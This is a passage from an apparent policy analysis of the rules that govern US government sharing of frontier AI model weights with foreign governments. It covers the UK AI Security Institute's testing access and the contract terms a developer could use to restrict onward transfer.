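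If the weights were classified, officials would have to follow the government's foreign disclosure policy before sharing them abroad, which requires the recipient to protect the material properly. Export rules also apply, but a license exception called GOV covers some shipments by US agencies and some to cooperating governments. A version built specifically for military use might instead fall under the State Department's arms export rules.

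None of these rules generally requires the government to tell the developer when it shares a copy. The Pentagon's definition of "government purpose" includes transfers to foreign governments, so a developer that granted government purpose rights might have permitted a transfer to an allied government without realizing it.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the June 2026 export order shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* says many allied governments were already relying on Mythos. A letter addressed to Anthropic wouldn't by itself have bound an agency that held its own copy of the weights, so officials might still have shared them under the ordinary rules.

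### Who arranged Britain's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements with the developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The US government doesn't give the institute a copy, and public accounts don't mention the institute receiving weights.

Washington can still influence that access. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that a US official described such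 reviews as the policy for "every new frontier model". The institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, perhaps after the American review.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume it will always have such access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to require access as a gap in British law.

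The reversal leaves open what American officials can do with a model they receive under the August framework. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown whether the unpublished framework prevents sharing with foreign governments. Executive Order 14409 requires "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but doesn't mention foreign governments or require the "trusted partners" who get early access to be American.

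### Terms that would narrow onward access

A developer has the most influence over these questions before it delivers the weights. A contract, or a court order setting conditions on delivery, could include the following terms:

- **Named users and purpose.** Only a specified office can use the copy, on a specified network and for a specified task. Any transfer to another agency needs the developer's written consent.
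- **Explicit data rights.** The contract treats the weights as restricted software and extends the same limits to retrained versions, with no automatic expansion after five years.
- **Contractor limits.** Contractors can work on the model only on government machines, and the developer can object to a competitor.
- **No foreign transfer.** The agency can't give the weights to an allied government, even for a purpose that its standard rules would allow.
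- **Advance notice.** The agency gives the developer at least ten working days' notice of any planned disclosure, including a presidential override under section 705(d), so that it can go to court.
- **Records and deletion.** The agency logs every copy, deletes them by a fixed date and certifies that it has done so.

The developer should also request confidential treatment under section 705(d), if that section applies, and get a written assurance of privacy to support withholding under exemption 4. These terms can't stop Congress from issuing a subpoena, and urgent or classified requests might need a shorter notice period. If an agency refused even to promise notice, the developer would have to trust every later recipient without knowing who they were.
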